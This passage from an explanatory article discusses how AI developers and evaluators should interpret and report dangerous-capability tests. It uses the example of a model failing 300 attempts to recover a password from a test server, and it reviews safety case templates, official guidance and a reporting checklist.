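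Showing a margin takes much less effort on easier tasks. If the model also failed on servers with far simpler flaws and plenty of hints, a better scaffold would have to close a much larger gap before the model could recover the password from the original server. But if the model solved nearly all the simpler servers, the evaluator would have no margin to report, however many times the model failed on the original one.

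As AI improves, developers will eventually be unable to show that their models lack dangerous capabilities. *Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as potentially strong but hard to sustain, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Developers then have to base their case for safety on safeguards or on other evidence about how the system behaves.

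### Putting the argument together

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how a developer could make an inability argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that the risk from a system is acceptable. In the template, the developer identifies the ways a model could cause harm, derives test tasks from each, defines the settings for those tasks and connects the results to the overall claim.

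For the password evaluation, the argument might have these parts:

| Part of the argument | What the evaluator has to show |
|---|---|
| The harm | Attackers might use the model to steal passwords from small servers |
| The test task | A model that could do this would also recover the password from the test server |
| The settings | The tools, budget and elicitation match what those attackers would have |
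| The result | The success rate is below the threshold |

The template is useful mainly because it shows critics where to look. More attempts strengthen only the last row, which often has the best evidence already. If the evaluator were 90% sure of each row and the doubts were independent, they would be only 66% sure that all four hold. Raising the last row to 99% would bring this to 72%, so after the first few thousand attempts, money is usually better spent on the other rows.

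The template doesn't supply the evidence, and it can't show that the developer has thought of every kind of harm. Someone who thinks attackers would use the model to attack large companies would reject the first row, and the 300 failures would not address that objection.

### What official guidance asks for

None of the main official documents sets a number of attempts that proves absence. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a first draft of voluntary guidance, in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose tests, run them, and analyse and report the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, it asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. This is sensible for most scores, but an evaluator who chose the standard error after 300 failures with no successes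 would report an uncertainty of zero.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more demanding. A guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects what the test is meant to measure rather than a fault in the test. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. Both would be hard to demonstrate for the 300 password failures until the evaluator had checked the scoring and tried more than one server. A developer and a regulator who agree on these principles could still disagree about whether 25 servers are enough.

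The Network's guide recommends several trials per question, a power calculation to choose the number of questions, and full logs. It also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and the form of the report before they get access to the model. However, the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests of agents, which use tools over many steps. It therefore doesn't explain what an evaluator can conclude from 300 failures by an agent.

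The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants assessments to have proper elicitation, suitable controls and an analysis that allows for statistical uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes disclosure principles for both developers and independent evaluators. These documents overlap on much of what a good report contains, but evaluators still have to choose a threshold and defend it.

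### What a report should state

This checklist draws mainly on the reporting template in Kaur and the criteria of McCaslin and colleagues. The right-hand column shows what the password evaluator could write after 300 failures and what is still missing.

| What to state | The password evaluation |
|---|---|
| The claim, its threshold and who it covers | One dated version of the model recovers the password in fewer than 0.10% of attempts, for a user with 50 attempts |
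| When the evaluator chose the threshold, and what would refute the claim | Before the test; the report also needs the rule for handling a success |
| The exact counts and their unit | No successes in 300 attempts: 15 on each of 20 prompts, with one server and one model |
| An upper bound for each kind of generalization | 0.99% for the average of these prompts on this server; up to 14% of similar prompts might always work; up to 95% of similar servers might be vulnerable |
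| How strongly attempts on one prompt resemble each other | Unknown; the evaluator should estimate it on an easier server |
| Tools, budget, sampling settings and safeguards | A command line and one million tokens per attempt; the report still needs the temperature, scaffold and safeguards |
| Elicitation, including what failed | Two days of work on prompts and no fine-tuning; the report still needs the discarded prompts |
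| Checks on the task and the scoring | A security tester's solution, an example of a failed attempt, and counts of refusals and attempts that ran out of tokens |
| The detection and false-positive rates | Unknown until the team has tested control models |
| Evidence other than repeated failure | None so far; results on easier servers could show a margin |
| Disagreements and independent checks | The names of any outside reviewers, and any objections they did not withdraw |
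| When the claim expires | At a stated date, or earlier if the provider changes the model |

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, but they know that someone outside the company has seen the evidence. Failed prompts are seldom dangerous to publish, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit the number of attempts.

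When a threshold is too low for any practical test to support, Kaur recommends saying so and naming the other evidence the claim depends on. The version of the password claim that covers 1,000 users needs both statements.

The evaluator cannot yet claim that the model lacks the capability, even for the user with 50 attempts. An accurate summary would be: "This version of the model failed all 300 attempts to recover the password from one test server, with 20 prompts and one million tokens per attempt. If the scoring is sound, its average success rate with these prompts is probably below 1%. We have not shown that it is below 0.10%, or that the model would fail with other prompts or on other servers."
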